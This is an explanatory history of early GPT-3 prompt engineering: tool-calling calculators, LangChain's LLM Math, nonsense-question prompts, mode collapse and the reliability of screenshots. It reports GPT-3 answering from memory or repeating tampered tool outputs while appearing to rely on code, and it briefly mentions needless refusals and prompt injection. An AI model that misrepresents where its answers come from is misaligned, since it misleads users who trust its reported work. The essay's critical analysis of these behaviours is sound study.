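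Karayev called it a glimpse of "our INCREDIBLE near future". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, often a critic of language models, called it a "nice step towards neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. Karayev also strongly advised against running the experiment on a local computer. His version no longer needed the user to paste the code, so the user might not see a harmful command before it ran.

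LangChain followed in October. Its founder, Harrison Chase, had noticed at meetups that people were building similar things with language models, and he collected the common patterns in a library. In Latent Space's *The Point of LangChain*, he recalled that the first release had three complete applications, including LLM Math, which used Goodside's prompt. The project's front page that October described the library as "largely inspired by a few projects seen on Twitter" (LangChain, 2022). LangChain's *llm_math* reference page gives a more direct source, saying the code was "heavily borrowed" from a program that Masad had published on Replit.

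LLM Math replaced Goodside's copying and pasting with a few lines of code. In LangChain's early source code, the stop sequence is the label that opens the output block, so it does the same job as "Out[" in the October prompt. The software runs the Python that GPT-3 writes and puts "Answer:" before the result. If GPT-3 uses the shorter template, the software returns its answer unchanged. In one example from the documentation, the user asks for 13 to the power of 0.3432. GPT-3 writes two lines of Python, and the user gets 2.4116004626599237.

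In the table above, Goodside had GPT-3 write the last line after seeing the result, but in LLM Math the software writes it. This means the model can't phrase the result as a sentence, but it also can't change the result.

### When the model ignores the result

In LangChain's more general agents, programs in which a model chooses its own actions, the model itself wrote the last line. These agents used a format like ReAct's, which Chase had added to LangChain on 26 October. In February 2023, the programmer John Wiseman posted a thread in which such an agent had to find the tenth Fibonacci number. The agent called a function that didn't exist, got an error, wrote the function, called it again and gave the right answer. Wiseman was amazed that it had debugged its own code, and the post had six million views.

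The blog post *GPT-3 will ignore tools when it disagrees with them* (vgel.me) pointed out that the answer hadn't come from the code. The new function returned its result without printing it, and the software passed only printed text back to the model. GPT-3 therefore received no result and gave the number from memory. Wiseman accepted the correction. Goodside's September template had asked for code that "prints what you need to know", which would have avoided this bug if the model had followed it.

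The blogger then tested how far GPT-3 relied on its tools by asking for the floor area of a room 1,065 metres wide and 88,675 metres long. With a calculator, the model gave the correct answer of 94,438,875 square metres. Without one, it wrote that it needed to multiply the length by the width, claimed that it now knew the answer, and gave 945,937,500, about ten times the correct figure. Goodside had described this behaviour in his prompt as an annoying tendency.

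Next, the blogger replaced the calculator's correct result with false ones. GPT-3 repeated a result that was one too low, and even repeated 2,882. When the result was 1, GPT-3 gave a different area, which was also wrong. There was no clear pattern near 2,000, where it repeated 2,001, 2,002 and 2,003 but not 2,000 or 2,004.

GPT-3 was just as inconsistent when it could produce the correct answer itself. In the Fibonacci task, it assigned a 99.65% probability to the correct number, 55, as the next text. When the blogger inserted 17 instead, the model reported 17, but when the blogger inserted the nonsense word "figwit", it answered 55.

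These are single trials with results that the blogger had tampered with, and 1 is an implausible result for a large product. Still, they affect how to read any similar demonstration. A correct answer after a piece of code shows that the model used the code only if it couldn't have produced the answer alone. The model probably couldn't have multiplied 37,593 by 67 without the code, but it could have given the tenth Fibonacci number. The blogger advised reading the full transcripts, not just the answers.

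### Code execution as a standard feature

OpenAI later built this loop into ChatGPT as Code Interpreter, which lets the model write Python, run it and read the result. In March 2025, Goodside noticed that OpenAI had quietly enabled it for more models, including the reasoning model o3-mini. Willison confirmed this with a test and described how such a model could write code, run it and keep revising it until it worked. This is the same kind of correction as the `import math` one, but on a larger scale and without a person pasting in the errors.

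Chase wrote in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* that by October 2025 the loop in which a model calls tools had become "synonymous with 'agents'". LangChain's packages had 80 million downloads a month. LangChain's current reference page, *LLMMathChain*, marks LLM Math as deprecated and recommends a replacement that uses models' built-in ability to call tools, so developers no longer have to start by telling the model that it can't do math.

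## What the demonstrations showed about the models, and how they were judged

Goodside's threads suggest that text-davinci-002 followed instructions, including page-long ones quite unlike the short requests in its training. They also suggest that it continued whatever kind of document the prompt resembled, as a base model does. His best prompts used both behaviors. The IPython prompt, for example, stated the task in English and relied on the format of an interactive session for the rest.

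The archived threads don't really test this explanation, because Goodside rarely compared a base model with a tuned one and sometimes named the model only as "GPT-3". *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, compares the two types. Given a prompt asking for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Janus then had both models imitate a Python interpreter producing the number. The tuned model's choices became fairly even, more even than davinci's but less even than code-davinci-002's. When Janus put the same code inside a chat, much of the improvement disappeared.

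The tuned model could still produce varied numbers, but only in the right kind of document. Gwern suggested in a reply to the post that this is because tuning trains the model to answer as one particular character, while Python's output looks the same whoever is using it. Tuning would therefore do little to change how the model continues a Python session. If so, Goodside's IPython format was an especially good choice for a tuned model. But this evidence comes from one task, and nobody seems to have run Goodside's own prompts on both kinds of model.

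The models' readiness to follow instructions was also a security weakness. In September 2022, Goodside's posts helped to publicise prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was only supposed to process.

### Nonsense questions

In June 2022, *The Economist* published an article by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter about the hollowness he saw in GPT-3's understanding. He and David Bender had asked it nonsense questions, and it had confabulated, giving specific, confident and false answers. In an excerpt posted by the forum user steeznson, GPT-3 gives the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also accepted that the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt twice. (The Channel question is less silly than it looks. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that an asylum seeker had walked through the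 tunnel in about 11 hours.)

Goodside recalled to Interconnects that someone, he believed Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, had fixed almost all of these answers by telling the model to reply "yo be real" to silly questions. He seems to have merged two episodes. Cammarata wrote the phrase in 2020, after the programmer Kevin Lacker had got GPT-3 to answer questions such as how many eyes the sun has. Cammarata's prompt introduced a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it gave two examples of nonsense questions.

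The LessWrong user rictic replied to Hofstadter in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, and Willison reproduced the prompt's wording in July 2022 in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. In the prompt, rictic just introduces a series of questions and tells the model to answer "yo be real" if they are nonsense, without the brilliant AI or the examples in Cammarata's prompt. This difference fits the change in the models. Users had only base models in 2020, so Cammarata set a scene and showed the pattern, whereas rictic could give an instruction by 2022.

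*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a longer version of Cammarata's prompt at temperature 0. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions involved information it had no access to, such as a stranger's email password.

Some other mistakes came from the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 at first objected to "How does a computer hard drive work?", because both of the examples that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two ordinary "how" questions to the prompt fixed this, and the totals count the corrected answer. GPT-3 also objected to a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, apparently because it had learned to associate those words with nonsense from an example about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen using rainbows.

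Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that rictic's prompt separated ordinary questions from unusual ones, and separated sense from nonsense only incidentally. He added a third option, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that the model couldn't answer, and gave three examples. He published every question he tried. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, an odd but meaningful question. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered seven questions outright, five of them correctly. Davis concluded that the model did better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was "certainly not reliable".

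A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* explained why the prompt might make the task too easy. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning the model should start with a very low probability that a question is nonsense, perhaps 1 in 10,000. The prompt announces that nonsense is coming, which might raise the probability to 1 in 3. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence,

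where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the question's wording is if it is nonsense than if it is sensible. To become 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1), a model starting from 1 in 10,000 needs evidence with a strength of about 40,000. Starting from 1 in 3, it needs only 8. A cheap clue, such as "transported" next to "Egypt", might be enough for the second but not the first. The numbers are guesses, but the argument fits the trouble with Hawaii.

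The answers also depended on the settings. One commenter asked text-davinci-002 for the names of President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, got "yo be real", and took this as a sign that the model couldn't tell nonsense questions from ones it couldn't answer. Another commenter repeated the question at a temperature of 0.7 and got several different pairs of names, as well as "yo be real". This commenter then had the software generate 20 answers to each question and keep the most likely one. GPT-3 now gave a sensible reply about Galileo visiting San Marino, writing that there was no record of it, but it still wrote "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants could fit in a Tesla.

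Hofstadter was therefore right about GPT-3's default behaviour, but his questions couldn't show that it had no way of recognising nonsense. The prompts showed that it had some ability to do so, though Davis showed that this ability was crude. After ChatGPT came out, a commenter linked to one of Goodside's posts as evidence that the new model handled Hofstadter's questions without a special prompt. Another commenter noted that such chatbots still often made things up.

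### Less varied answers

Janus's random numbers are an example of mode collapse, a strong bias towards particular outputs. Mode collapse involved more than picking the most likely word. Janus took an answer text-davinci-002 had given to "Are bugs real?" and inserted a strange clause about people who mistake shadows for substance. The model's continuation took account of the clause but had the same final sentence as before, that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real.

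Raising the temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. The formula for temperature shows how this can happen. A token that is *k* times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is *k*^(1/*T*) times as likely at temperature *T*. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the most likely token is 100 million times as likely as each of 50,000 nonsensical ones, so nonsense hardly ever appears. At 1.9, that token is only about 16,000 times as likely as each nonsensical one, and the nonsensical tokens together are about three times as likely as it is. Sensible alternatives also become likelier, but there are far fewer of them.

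Janus first blamed RLHF. But OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, so the cause is less clear, though the observations are still valid. Fine-tuning on highly rated answers may be enough to produce the effect, or the model may have learned it from answers written by RLHF models.

Some loss of variety also helps the user. One commenter argued that a model that assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true should write "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" the rest. But variety is useful when the user plans to choose the best of several outputs, as Goodside recommended for serious work.

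Mode collapse may have misled Goodside in one case. He posted GPT-3's attempts to describe letters, which seemed to show that it had no knowledge of their shapes. Janus noticed that the descriptions rearranged the same few parts, such as rectangles and curved lines, and guessed that the model was text-davinci-002. Janus got fairly accurate descriptions from it with a few-shot prompt whose examples described each letter in a different way.

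Gwern's old warning that a bad answer may be due to the prompt applies here. But when a reader put the question to davinci, the base model, it produced only more questions, as if continuing a questionnaire. It therefore doesn't follow that tuning had hidden something the base model would have shown.

Goodside thought tuning had both benefits and drawbacks. He told Interconnects that the release of ChatGPT was probably the biggest event in the history of prompt engineering, because it made prompting much easier. But when Semafor asked whether people like him would rather have the raw models, he said "Absolutely". He mentioned needless refusals and the "alignment tax", a drop in benchmark scores after such training. He also missed the fun of giving a model an invented word, "fluxeluvevologist", with the start of a dictionary entry, and getting back a ridiculous etymology.

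Hofstadter objected to this same behaviour. The 2022 models often didn't distinguish between continuing a text and answering a question unless the prompt made the difference explicit, so they could answer a question with a made-up etymology that would fit well in a dictionary entry.

Base models have also come to behave more like tuned ones since then. Goodside found that the base version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, acted like a ChatGPT-style assistant when he prompted it in an instruction format. He attributed this to the many chatbot conversations now on the web. A base model trained on them can continue a plain request as it would one of those conversations, but GPT-3 had few such examples in its training data.

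### What a screenshot can prove

A screenshot shows that a model produced a text at least once, but not how often it would do so or why. If a prompt works one time in ten, someone who runs it 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting at least one success to post (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88).

Goodside took more care to avoid or disclose cherry-picking than most people posting GPT-3's outputs. In several threads he used temperature 0, where rerunning the prompt gives practically the same answer, and said he hadn't cherry-picked. When he had, mildly, he admitted it. These precautions only rule out choosing among outputs, and he could still choose among prompts and questions. He told Semafor that prompt engineering got its name from the practice of trying many prompts and taking "whichever one works best". His threads mostly don't record the versions that failed.

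When mode collapse makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, one screenshot represents that prompt quite well, even at a higher temperature, but it may not represent similar prompts. Janus found that a completely different request for a random number often changed text-davinci-002's most likely number, and that the model usually gave the new number just as high a probability.

Janus's own screenshots were open to the same doubt. They made it look as if text-davinci-002 almost always answered "Are bugs real?" by writing that there was no one answer. A reader who reran the prompt found that only about 36% of answers began that way, and that about half simply said bugs were real. When "Please answer clearly and concisely" was added before the question, over 95% of answers were straightforward. These results weakened the most memorable example of reduced variety, but the general point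 still held.

Goodside's readers could make the same kind of check through his Playground links until OpenAI withdrew the model in January 2024. Academic work had faced this problem in March 2023, when the Twitter user jkronand complained that OpenAI was ending support for code-davinci-002 with three days' notice, although a year of research on prompting had relied on it. OpenAI kept it available to researchers who applied for access. Without the model, readers of a paper such as *PAL* still have its test questions and scores, while readers of a thread have only the examples its author chose, and in the archived copies often just the text around them.

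Screenshots also lose detail, such as a stray space at the end of a prompt. Goodside later had the same complaint about academic papers. He often couldn't tell which parts of a printed prompt the model received literally and which the researchers filled in. He suggested to Interconnects that papers print the Python code that produces the prompt.

Goodside also argued that a good demonstration can show what a model does with the best prompt, which a benchmark may not. Benchmarks usually give every model much the same prompt, because it would be hard to show that someone had tried equally hard to find the best one for each. But a person with a real problem does look for the best prompt, and wants to know what the model can do with it. The threads are therefore fairly strong evidence of what text-davinci-002 could do for a skilled user, but poor evidence of what an ordinary user could expect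 from it.

### Reception and later career

Willison and other programmers admired the design of the prompts. The machine learning researcher Mikio Braun shared one of Goodside's posts and called it prompt engineering "on a completely new level", but wrote that he couldn't help seeing GPT-3 as something that would "bullshit its way through a conversation". He thought it had more or less been trained to do that, since it produced plausible sentences. The two reactions are compatible, because Goodside's calculator prompt was itself an attempt to work around GPT-3's made-up answers.

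Goodside joined Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, around the time ChatGPT came out. By July 2023 he was its lead prompt engineer, a job that Semafor noted hadn't existed a year earlier. Much of his work was red teaming, or looking for ways to make a model misbehave before users find them. He said he had wanted to make models safer and more reliable, and that few jobs let someone work on this directly.

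Goodside said he posted partly to get hired, which is a reason for some caution, since a person looking for work has an incentive to post successes. That incentive doesn't explain why he also reported failures and conceded that an idea was old in some threads. After he was hired, he posted less. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that this was because he had a young daughter and less need to be noticed, and because much of the AI industry was now his employer's customer, which made irreverent posts harder.

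Some people doubted that prompt engineering had a future as a job. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called it a "transitory term" that mattered only because of flaws in the models. Goodside told Semafor that this was probably true in the long run. He expected people to ask for harder things as models improved, such as a novel without plot holes instead of an essay, and thought prompting would move to those tasks.

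Most of the tricks from 2022 have become unnecessary, as Sutskever predicted. Developers have trained models to reason step by step and to call tools, and ChatGPT no longer needed the "yo be real" instruction for Hofstadter's questions. Assigning the model a role, as in "You are GPT-3" or Cammarata's "brilliant AI", is still common, but it doesn't reliably improve answers, as Khan and colleagues found with unconventional roles.

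Goodside described prompt engineering as a sort of experimental branch of the models. If a trick is good enough to use in every prompt, developers build it in, and people stop thinking of it as prompting.

The remaining work, as Goodside described it, was closer to ordinary engineering. He advised The Cognitive Revolution's listeners to start with a simple instruction and add solved examples until no more would fit, then to choose the most relevant examples for each case, and to consider fine-tuning only after that. At every stage, they should look for a part of the task that a smaller model or an ordinary program could handle. He thought people often forgot to do this and put too little work into their examples, especially for cases where the right output was unclear.

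Goodside described the change as going from poetry to programming, and gave it as another reason for his silence, because "nobody really wants to do code review on x.com". His prediction about harder tasks has held up if this work counts as prompt engineering, though a data scientist would have recognised much of it before GPT-3. He admitted to Interconnects that believing in the importance of prompt engineers was "maybe somewhat self-serving".
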